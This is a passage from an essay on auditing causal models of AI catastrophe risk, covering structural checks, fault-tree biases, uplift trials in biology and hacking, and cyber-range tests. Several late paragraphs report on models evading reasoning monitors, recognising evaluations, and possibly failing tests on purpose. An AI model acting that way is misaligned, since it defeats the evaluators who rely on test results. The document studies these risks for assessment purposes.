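The example of the attacker who needs malware and a password follows the second pattern, with the AI capability as M. Learning that the attacker has written the malware gives us information about the password only if we don't already know whether the attacker has the capability.

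In the third, less intuitive pattern, knowing an outcome makes two unrelated facts informative about each other. Suppose that half of attackers are skilled, half of targets have weak defences, and the two are unrelated. An attack succeeds if either condition holds and fails otherwise. Two thirds of successful attacks then involve a skilled attacker. If we also learn that the target of a successful attack had strong defences, we can be certain that the attacker was skilled.

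In a larger diagram, a path between two events is blocked if it contains either a known event in one of the first two patterns, or an event in the third pattern that is unknown and has no known effects. If every path between the two events is blocked, the diagram implies that they are independent.

An auditor can have a program list these independences and then turn each into a question for experts. A network of ten events with at most two parents each has no more than 17 arrows, so at least 28 of the 45 pairs are unconnected, and each of those pairs provides at least one question. For Barrett and Baum's fault tree, the auditor might ask: "Suppose you learn that the takeoff was too fast for anyone to intervene. Would that change your estimate of whether people could make the AI's goals safe?" Their discussion implies that the estimate would change, so their tree would fail this test.

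The experts shouldn't see the diagram, because it would reveal which answers the modeller expects. The auditor should also include some pairs that the diagram does connect, so that "no change" isn't always the expected answer. *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) reports that modellers usually settle the structure in ordinary conversation before asking for probabilities. An auditor can therefore run this check before anyone starts estimating them.

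Some independence assumptions don't show up as missing arrows. An event with five yes-or-no parents needs 32 probabilities, so modellers often assume that each parent acts through its own separate mechanism, which reduces the number to about five. Drury and colleagues call this assumption "often unjustified and overly strong". Suppose capable AI tools alone give a 30% chance of a large increase in phishing, and weak detection alone gives 10%. If they act separately, the two together give 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 37%. If the tools are especially effective against weak detection, the true figure might be 70%. An auditor should also ask whether one cause changes the effect of another. As a compromise, Drury and colleagues suggest grouping causes that interact and assuming independence only between groups.

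This check doesn't apply to Carlsmith's model, because each of its six probabilities is conditional on all the earlier premises, so the model contains no independence assumptions that an expert could reject. The check also can't detect every reversed arrow, because the first two patterns imply the same independences. Pitchforth and Mengersen say that tests based on d-separation measure reliability (internal consistency), not validity. If all the experts have overlooked the same common cause, they will all confirm that the arrow should be missing. Where data on the events exist, an analyst can test the assumptions against the data with methods such as the one in *A Graphical Approach to Diagnosing the Validity of the Conditional Independence Assumptions*.

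### Changing one arrow at a time

Modellers routinely vary their numbers to see how much the result changes. Pitchforth and Mengersen point out that the same test works just as well on a model's structure. The auditor deletes, adds or reverses one arrow, recalculates the result, and undoes the change before trying the next. In a network of ten events, each of the 45 pairs can have no arrow or an arrow in either direction. That leaves two alternatives to each pair's current state, so there are at most 90 changes to try, which a computer can do quickly.

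The network of warning incidents shows what to record. It has three arrows: from the difficulty of alignment to incidents, from difficulty to catastrophe, and from incidents to catastrophe. Deleting an arrow means the event it pointed to needs new probabilities. Here, the new probabilities are the old ones averaged over the deleted parent, so that the event is as likely as before given its remaining parents.

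| Change to the diagram | Overall risk | Risk if somebody causes an incident | Risk if somebody prevents all incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 16% | 22% |
| Delete difficulty → incident | 19.9% | 16% | 22% |
| Delete incident → catastrophe | 18.9% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Delete difficulty → catastrophe | 18.9% | 26% | 15.1% |
| Reverse difficulty → incident | 18.9% | 26% | 15.1% |

The auditor should record every result that somebody might act on, not just the overall risk. None of the changes to the arrows moves the overall risk by more than a percentage point, while varying the probability that alignment is hard from 0.3 to 0.7 moves it from 12.9% to 24.9%. But for someone deciding whether to prevent incidents, the arrows matter more than that probability. The original diagram implies that preventing incidents raises the risk, whatever the probability is, and the last two changes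 in the table reverse that conclusion.

Changing one arrow at a time can also miss a common cause completely. In the ten-step attack, treating the steps as independent gives a 2.8% chance of success, while a shared AI capability gives 17.5%. If an auditor starts with the independent version and adds an arrow from the capability to the first step, keeping that step's average success rate at 70%, the result is still 2.8%, because a cause that affects only one step can't make two steps succeed together. Adding a second arrow raises it only to 3.1%. To see the full effect, the auditor has to add all ten arrows at once. Trying every combination of changes isn't feasible, since ten events allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ diagrams without loops. A practical solution is to choose plausible common causes, such as AI capability, attacker skill or the speed of takeoff, and test each by adding all its arrows together.

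At a workshop organised by Jackson and colleagues, 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance proposed two related tests of a model's quality. One is ordinary sensitivity analysis. If large changes in a parameter hardly affect the result, an error in that parameter matters less. We learn little from this test when a model only multiplies, because halving any factor halves the result. Ranking the premises of Carlsmith's model by sensitivity would show only how wide a range the modeller gave each one.

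The other test uses Shapley values, which divide a change in the result among the inputs responsible for it. Suppose AI raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8 at one step and from 0.5 to 0.9 at another. The chance of succeeding at both rises from 0.25 to 0.72. Improving the first step adds 0.15 if the second is still at 0.5, but 0.27 if the second has already risen to 0.9. The first step's Shapley value is the average of these, 0.21, and the second step's is 0.26. An auditor can repeat the calculation with other experts' numbers and check whether the second step still has the larger value.

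According to Jackson and colleagues, a stable ranking shows that the structure is internally coherent, though not that it matches real-world risk. It may not even show coherence, because if the experts all give similar numbers, the ranking will be stable in almost any diagram, including one with a reversed arrow. An event that the modeller left out has no Shapley value, so it can't appear in the ranking.

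### Giving several teams the same brief

An auditor can find out how much a diagram depends on who drew it by asking several teams to draw it without seeing each other's work. Each team gets the same outcome, deadline and definitions. In the first round, the teams choose their own events, which shows whether they agree about what matters. In the second, they all use the same list of events so that the auditor can compare their arrows.

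Agreement can look higher than it is, because most pairs of events have no arrow in any team's diagram. Suppose two teams each draw 12 arrows among ten events, with six arrows the same and the rest connecting different pairs. The teams agree about 33 of the 45 pairs, or 73%, but they share only six of the 18 arrows that either team drew, or 33%. Two teams drawing 12 arrows each at random would share 1.6 on average, so these teams agree more than they would by chance but still disagree about most of the links. The auditor can then ask both teams for numbers and check whether the disagreement affects the result.

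The test of Meyer's program AMTAIR included a similar but easier exercise, in which two people separately extracted the structure of the same papers. This measures whether people read a text the same way, but two readers who agree about what Carlsmith wrote can still draw different diagrams of AI risk.

Pitchforth and Mengersen describe an easier test for an auditor who has only one diagram. The auditor shows experts the original among several altered versions and asks them to choose the correct one. If six out of ten experts pick the original from five versions, guessing is an unlikely explanation, since it would produce a result at least that good less than 1% of the time. The experts shouldn't have helped to build the model, and they shouldn't recognise it. That would exclude many AI safety researchers from testing a model based on Carlsmith's report. When there are too few experts for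 a separate group, Pitchforth and Mengersen suggest other precautions, such as asking experts to assess their answers from a rival's point of view.

Disagreement between teams is easier to interpret than agreement, because it means the brief was ambiguous or at least one diagram is wrong. Teams may agree because the causal links are clear or because they have all read the same few texts. An auditor could make agreement more informative by including a team from another field, such as reactor safety, and giving it a brief that doesn't mention any existing model.

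### What people miss in an incomplete fault tree

An experiment from 1978 suggests that asking experts whether a diagram is complete is an unreliable check, because they are poor judges of it. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe in *Facts vs. Fears* how they showed college students a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh category covered all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each category.

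Two other groups of students saw trees with three of the six branches missing. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the categories probably didn't cover everything. If the students had allowed for the missing branches, their figure for "all other problems" would have included everything the first group assigned to those branches. The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

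| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" with full adjustment | "Other" as estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students moved only 16% of the missing share to "other" in the first case and 28% in the second. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41%, but there were few of them and they still missed more than half. A second study replicated the findings with a different question. People who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures were less likely overall.

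Similarly, the later paper *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still didn't adjust fully. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three possible explanations: availability (people don't think of the missing causes), ambiguity (it is unclear what belongs in each category), and credibility (people trust the tree they see). The explanation matters to an auditor because prompting experts to list more causes would help with availability, but not necessarily with ambiguity or credibility.

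The original paper, republished as Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), *Fault Trees Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation*, also found that people considered a branch more important when it was presented as two branches. This complicates the comparison in the table, because the standard for full adjustment came from people who saw the full tree, not from repair records. The full tree's extra branches may have led them to put too little under "other".

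Given these findings, experts who see a detailed diagram will probably give too little probability to catch-all nodes such as "other failure" in Barrett and Baum's tree. The second study also suggests that an incomplete diagram can lower people's estimate of the total risk. An auditor should therefore ask experts for their overall estimate before showing them the diagram.

An auditor can also repeat the experiment on a risk model by removing a major branch and showing the rest to new experts. If they barely notice the gap, their assurance that the original diagram is complete is weak evidence that it is. The test can't reveal what else is missing, because the auditor can only remove branches that somebody has already thought of.

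An auditor looking for new branches could start with past mistakes. Slovic and colleagues list common ways experts overlook or misjudge routes to disaster, and most of these can be turned into questions about AI.

| What experts overlooked | Their example | Question for an AI risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Operators at Three Mile Island repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems | Do the safeguards work if people misuse them? |
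| How the parts of a system interact | On early DC-10 aircraft, loss of pressure in the cargo hold destroyed vital controls | Can the failure of one safeguard disable another? |
| Slow, cumulative harm | Scientists were slow to discover what acid rain does to ecosystems | Does the diagram include a gradual loss of control? |
| People's response to safety measures | Dams and levees encouraged building on flood plains, and average yearly losses rose | Would a safeguard encourage developers to release riskier systems? |
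| Common causes of failure | One fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged all five emergency cooling systems | What could defeat every layer at once? |

It also helps if modellers record the factors they chose to leave out. *A framework to present Bayesian networks to domain experts and potential users* proposes documenting these factors along with the knowledge that supports or conflicts with the network. Experts without technical training could then criticise the model.

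No one can guarantee that a list of scenarios is complete. Jackson and colleagues note that there is no objective standard for a sufficient set, and that even in cybersecurity the models cover only part of the risk. They warn that many current methods may therefore give only lower bounds on the risk. Such a model can still be used to identify the main pathways or compare safeguards, but it is less suitable for showing that a system is safe. Suppose a regulator allows a risk of 3%. If the estimates for the included pathways are sound and add up to 4%, the system is over the limit. If they add up to 2%, the system could still be over the limit because of pathways the model omits.

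### Keeping several diagrams

If more than one diagram is still plausible after the checks, an auditor can keep them all. Workshop participants increasingly agreed that the field should expect to need several models. One reason is that different questions require different models. A regulator judging whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold needs a model that is clear about the area around that threshold, while a regulator choosing between safeguards needs one that represents their causal effects accurately. The other reason is that comparing models with different structures shows which assumptions matter most.

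Models that disagree about the size of a risk may also disagree about which safeguard is best. The next table compares two safeguards against the ten-step attack under three structures. The first safeguard reduces the chance that an attacker has a strong AI from 50% to 30%. In the structure with two capabilities, it makes the same reduction for each capability. The second halves the success rate at one step, whatever AI the attacker has.

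| Structure | No safeguard | Fewer attackers have a strong AI | One step is harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One capability affects all ten steps | 17.5% | 10.5% | 8.7% |
| Two unrelated capabilities affect five steps each | 9.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| All ten steps are independent | 2.8% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Average | 10.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |

Averaged across the three structures, the two safeguards look almost equally good, but making one step harder is better under the first structure and restricting access to strong AI is better under the other two. A regulator who saw only the averages wouldn't know that the choice depends on whether one capability affects every step. The auditor should report the result for each structure as well as the average.

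The average also depends on which diagrams the auditor includes. If experts have already rejected the independence assumption in the third diagram, keeping that diagram would lower the estimated risk without justification. Removing it raises the average risk with no safeguard from 10.0% to 13.6%. An auditor should discard diagrams that have failed a check before averaging the rest. Even then, the results can all be wrong in the same direction if every diagram omits the same pathway.

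### Errors that every expert shares

Having someone independent run these checks can reduce the risk of shared errors. Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which developers build the models and independent experts audit them. The workshop's participants added that an organisation shouldn't audit a developer's model if it also provides services to that developer. But even a financially independent auditor may share the modeller's beliefs if both learned about AI risk from the same literature, and so may ask the wrong questions and find the answers reassuring.

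Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known engineers to predict how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer also gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the ranges had been as reliable as intended and the engineers' errors had been independent, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128. Comparing the engineers' answers with each other could have shown how much they disagreed, but finding that all seven ranges were wrong required knowing the true height.

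## What outside evidence could confirm or refute a link?

Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe the way anyone could check the seven engineers' ranges once the embankment had failed, and years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence. Suppose one model puts the yearly chance of an AI-aided epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. The probability of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% on the first model and 86% on the second. Someone who thought the two models equally likely at the start would, after those ten years, give the lower estimate a probability of 53%.

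Individual links are easier to check because many concern events that researchers can observe. For example, an epidemic started by a home-made virus requires somebody to do the laboratory work, and untrained people can attempt a harmless version of that work today. Jackson and colleagues call this kind of check partial validation, and recommend comparing a study's result with the model's estimate before adding the result to the model. A result that modellers have already used to set an estimate can't also test that estimate.

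Such checks are more useful for refuting a model than for confirming it. A badly wrong factor makes the whole product wrong unless another error offsets it, but confirming one factor leaves the others as doubtful as before.

### A randomised trial in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run in the summer of 2025, that tested whether chatbots help novices with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading chatbots of the time, with safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants any techniques. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA,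 and producing a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Because the assignment was random, prior skill shouldn't explain a difference between the groups.

Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, had arranged for 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict these figures before they knew the results. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

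| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The trial refuted the panel's figure of 27% for the AI group. At that success rate, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The results were still compatible with the panel's view of uplift, because with nine successes in all, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes every ratio in the table. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

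A risk model that multiplies a baseline by an uplift can be right about one number and wrong about the other. When Hong and colleagues pooled data from all the tasks after the trial, they estimated a ratio of 1.3 for the core tasks, with a range from 0.7 to 2.4. The virologists overestimated the success rates most, yet their two medians imply almost exactly that ratio.

The result also slightly lowered an estimate of the final harm. Of the 65 panel members who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The small change may be reasonable, because the question included accidental laboratory leaks, and a trained biologist could cause an outbreak without the help that the trial measured.

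Forecasters also said how high they would put the risk after a future trial, depending on its results. The median was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. These answers roughly fit a model in which 0.2 percentage points of the 0.3% risk are unrelated to novices' skill and the other 0.1 grows in proportion to their success rate. That model gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7% at 25% success and 1.2% at 50%. Medians can't show how any one forecaster reasons, but the fit suggests that the panel thinks about a third of the 0.3% risk passes through this link.

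### Where did the novices fail?

Hong and colleagues also recorded progress at 22 steps within the tasks. For 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step, but no larger share finished the core sequence. Multiplying a separate uplift for each step can miss this pattern. Suppose that 40 of 100 novices pass an early step without AI and 20 of them go on to finish. With AI, 60 pass the early step, but the extra 20 are weaker and only two of them finish, so 22 finish in total. A modeller who raised the first factor from 0.4 to 0.6 and left the second at 0.5 would have predicted 30.

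People disagreed about why the AI group did no better. One explanation was that its members lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing the work. Records from the DNA task seemed to support this, because of the 56 members of the AI group who requested the right materials, only 12 (21%) completed the hands-on part and made the right product.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the laboratory notebooks and chat transcripts. Many of the 56 people had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. A large part of the failure therefore came before the hands-on work, at a step where the chatbots often gave wrong advice.

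This changes what the trial implies about newer systems, because better chatbots would make little difference if practical skill were the main barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed correct advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have made the right product, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose the wrong pieces may also have been clumsier in the laboratory.

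Chatbots of the same generation looked far more useful for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and found that those with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four tests with expert scores, the novices with AI did better than the experts. The chatbots alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the chatbots' abilities.

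A modeller who used the 4.2 as the uplift for an attacker's laboratory work would have had a figure well above the 1.3 that Hong and colleagues estimated. SaferAI's cyber models also depend on the link from test scores to real ability, which in those models is based on expert judgment. The University of Virginia has received $3.4 million to study this link in biology, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

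### A cybersecurity trial that soon went out of date

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial of hacking, which the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND, a research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave 157 people three simulated attacks to carry out, each a chain of challenges. Half of the participants had AI. Almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without it, and the differences in completion rates between the two groups were mostly too small to be statistically significant. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and five points higher among people with technical experience.

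The hacking trial measured the link from AI access to a low-skilled attacker's success while safeguards were on, and half of the people with AI met refusals. In the biology trial, the safety classifiers were off, so a modeller can't treat the two results as estimates of the same thing. The hacking result already includes part of the effect of a safeguard, and a model with a separate factor for refusals would count that effect twice.

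Four weeks after RAND published the trial, the same team published a retest, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). They gave the challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, and wrote prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the total cost was less than $20.

The trial's numbers may still be correct for a person who asks a chatbot for advice. But an attack no longer has to depend on that person's own skill, so a diagram with a single route from chatbot to novice to attack now lacks a pathway. Correcting the number on the old route wouldn't add the missing one.

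The retest also showed that one attempt can affect another. One AI model saved time and money by using the progress that a different model had already made on the same target. SaferAI's formula multiplies the number of attempts by a single probability of success. If each failed attempt leaves progress that the next attacker can use, that probability rises with the number of attempts.

### Simulated attacks on whole networks

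Researchers can use a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, to measure the success rate of an entire attack chain instead of multiplying estimates for each step. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two ranges at the AI Security Institute, one with a 32-step attack on a company and one with a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In tests the institute published later, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the company attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten.

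An expert who gave each of the 32 steps a 90% chance and multiplied those chances together would have predicted a success rate of about 3%. A 60% success rate requires an average of about 98% per step if the steps are independent, or a lower average if they tend to succeed or fail together. Logs of where the failed runs stopped could help distinguish these explanations. The shorter attack was also harder, so the number of steps in a diagram is a poor guide to how unlikely the outcome is.

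These ranges leave out two links. The attacker starts inside the network, so the tests don't cover getting in, which SaferAI's experts thought was one of the steps where AI helped most. The networks are also undefended, so the tests can't measure how often a security team would notice the attack.

The institute then built harder ranges. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the hardest, a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route. Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest in 5 hours 18 minutes for about $50 of computing. No security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model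 a head start.

If the true success rate under these conditions were below 78%, twelve successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. A modeller can therefore use a high success rate for an undefended network of this kind, allowing for the head start. The rate for a defended network is still a guess. If a security team would stop nine in ten such attacks, it could be as low as 10%.

Tests like these have already changed one published estimate. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that AI systems can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut this to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and later models exceeded that trend. Over a year, task length would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the older rate and 5.9 at the newer one. Anyone who used the older figure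 in a forecast for 2027 would need to redo the forecast.

### Incident records and backtests

In a backtest, the modeller enters past conditions and compares the model's output with what happened, as titotal did by running the *AI 2027* model back to 2022. Modellers have more outcomes to compare against for cyberattacks than for AI research, but the records are poor. Jackson and colleagues report that damage estimates vary widely between sources, that incident reports often omit which AI tools or abilities were involved, and that databases of software flaws seldom record AI's part in an attack even when other sources confirm it.

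Under-reporting is most misleading when the reporting rate changes over time. Suppose a model predicts that AI will raise the number of successful ransomware attacks by half, and the recorded number rises from 40 to 60. If victims reported 40% of attacks in both years, the true number rose from 100 to 150 and the prediction was right. If the reporting rate rose from 40% to 60%, there were 100 attacks in both years and AI had no effect. A new law that requires companies to report attacks could cause such an increase in reporting.

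A model can also pass a backtest of its total because errors in its factors cancel out. If it has twice the real number of attackers and half their real success rate, it still gives the correct number of successful attacks. But it would mislead a government about the effect of arresting half of the groups or patching half of the flaws if either measure also changed how the remaining attackers behaved. Checking each factor against its own record is safer. For example, police and security companies can estimate the number of active groups without knowing how often the groups succeed.

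Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that matches cases of AI misuse with malicious activity online. A backtest of uplift has to combine developers' data on misuse with security companies' data on attacks.

### Forecasts that come due early

A forecast of a catastrophe in 2060 can't be checked for decades, but many models also imply predictions about next year. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median respondent expected AI to match such a team only after 2030, but when the researchers gave virologists the test for comparison, they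 found that AI had already done so.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that 59% of these experts had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The date they forecast was still wrong by at least five years, which is a strong reason to distrust forecasts that AI's performance on tests will improve slowly.

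The news had a less clear effect on the estimate of risk. By the experts' conditional forecast, the estimate should have risen towards 1.5%. Yet before seeing the results of the biology trial, the panel that Parry and colleagues later surveyed gave a median of 0.3% for a similar event in 2028, which shows no sign of a fivefold rise. The two panels may have had different members, and the later question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, which should have made the answer slightly higher.

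One explanation is that when the forecasters supposed that AI could match virologists, they imagined a world that had changed more. Once AI could match them and little had happened, the forecasters may have decided that the test measured less than they had thought. That could be a sensible revision of the link from test score to danger, or it could be an excuse, because someone who revises the link every time AI reaches a threshold can never be proved wrong. It is easier to tell which if forecasters write down beforehand what each result would mean, as Active Site's forecasters did.

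A repeat of the trial may soon test their forecasts. They expect 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, with the middle half of answers between 6% and 7.5%, and 11% to succeed in 2030. If the chatbots' bad advice was a main cause of failure in 2025, the success rate in a repeat with current systems could easily fall outside the 2026 range.

### When tests stop being informative

Tests lose their value as AI systems improve. A low score was once clearly reassuring, because a system that knew less virology than a virologist probably couldn't train a novice. When every leading system scores near full marks, we can no longer use the score to tell a slightly dangerous system from a very dangerous one. Sperisen and colleagues think hacking challenges are near that point. They want tests on cyber ranges (simulated networks) with active defenders, which cost more and give results that depend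 on the defenders' skill.

Trials with people can still separate such systems, but they are slow. In a post for METR (2026), one of the biology trial's researchers reports that the trial took four people more than a year, and that developers launched four new frontier models while it ran. Money was a smaller obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with about $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. The researcher proposes a trial every six months to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each model in between. The proposal covers only releases that developers can reverse, which excludes models that anyone can download.

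Trials are also losing their AI-free comparison groups. Jackson and colleagues warn that it will become harder to find out how attackers perform without AI, because AI is becoming part of ordinary work and nobody records its use. In the biology trial, the organisers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still said they had occasionally used AI to help with the study. Suppose that AI doubles an attacker's chance of success and that half of a supposedly AI-free group secretly uses it. That group then succeeds 1.5 times as often as it would without AI, and the measured uplift is 2 / 1.5 = 1.33 instead of 2. Using old records as the baseline would avoid this problem, but the attackers in those records faced different defences.

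The hardest problem to correct is a system recognising that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

How much this matters depends on the link. Because a system can't break into a network without the ability to do so, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes are sound evidence of that ability, whatever it knew about the test. A failure is weaker evidence of inability, since a system can fail a hacking test on purpose.

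For links about behaviour, such as whether a deployed system would seek power, good test results can be weak evidence because an unsafe system may recognise the tests and behave well. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a safe one passes every test. An unsafe one has an 80% chance of recognising the whole series of tests and passing them all. If it doesn't recognise them, it has a 50% chance of misbehaving in each test. After 20 clean results, the probability that the system is unsafe has fallen only from 50% to 44%. If unsafe systems couldn't recognise tests, it would have fallen to about one in a million. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because a system that recognises the series would pass those too.

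### What Three Mile Island showed about a reactor model

Nuclear engineers once had to judge a model of an accident that hadn't yet happened. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, directed by Norman Rasmussen, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a group under the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The group approved of fault trees and event trees and wanted the NRC to use them more. But it couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and it concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

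Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and cooling water drained away. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and roughly half of the core melted. American power reactors had by then run for about 450 reactor-years. At the study's central figure of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in that time was about 2%. One accident can't establish a rate, but this one was more consistent with the Lewis review's verdict on the margins of error than with the study's central figure.

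Three Mile Island supported the study's causal structure more than its numerical estimate. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a very large pipe. The study had found that small leaks, equipment faults and human error contributed more to the risk, and the accident was of that kind. The fault trees were weaker on operators' actions, because they mostly represented failures to act, whereas at Three Mile Island operators interfered with a working safety system. The study had also examined two plants by other manufacturers, so its trees didn't describe this reactor's design.

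In 1977, 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor by the same manufacturer. Operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was at low power and they noticed the open valve in time. Information about that link was therefore available before the accident, but it didn't reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

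The NRC afterwards began a programme to study such precursors, prompted by the Lewis review. Analysts take a real event and use the plant's model to estimate the chance that it would have led to core damage. AI modellers could do the same with serious incidents. If ten incidents in five years each had a 1% chance of turning into a catastrophe, the yearly risk from incidents of that kind was about 2%. The 1% would still come from a model, and the count of ten would depend on developers reporting what happened. But the calculation starts from real events, and analysts can repeat it every year.

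### Who does the checking?

Measure 3.3 of the EU's Code of Practice covers risk modelling by providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Jackson and colleagues explain that the Code requires "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts don't agree on what they are. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that the safety practices emerging among AI developers are often out of line with established risk management and may undermine it. A developer could therefore comply with an untested diagram, as long as other developers' diagrams were no better.

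Developers publish evaluation results, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the lack of a standard template makes results hard to compare between companies. Concerns about under-reporting also came up at their workshop. Aguirre and colleagues want regulators to require developers to report how much uplift their models could provide. Those reports would supply numbers for one link but wouldn't show how the developer thinks the links fit together.

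Some details of a risk model could help an attacker, so the workshop's participants favoured showing some readers more than others. They thought a model's structure is often more useful to outsiders than its exact numbers, and less sensitive. This suits an audit of causal assumptions. A developer could publish which events its model includes and which it treats as independent, and show each step's success rate only to a trusted body.

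The participants suggested that developers build the basic risk models and that outsiders challenge them with their own information. Assigning evaluators at random would stop a developer from choosing a lenient one. As an example of how to encourage incident reporting, they pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs as a neutral third party because airlines were reluctant to report directly to their regulator. They also proposed legal protection for companies that disclose a danger in good faith before they have fixed it.

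The most practical of their proposals is a register of assumptions. For each number, it would list the modeller's assumptions, evidence and confidence, so that people could see which entries a new finding affects. It could also cover the missing arrows, and an auditor could state what result would refute each entry. For example, one entry might have recorded the assumption that low-skilled attackers can't complete a difficult attack even with AI, citing the RAND trial as evidence. It might have said that this assumption holds only until an AI system solves the same challenges without expert help. AI agents available in April 2026 met that condition, three months after the trial ended and a month before RAND published it.

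Most participants thought that events like this should trigger an update, and that scheduled updates should only be a supplement. But someone has to notice the events, and some of the best evidence about how attackers use AI is in developers' usage logs. An independent body could maintain the register only if developers gave it access to those logs.
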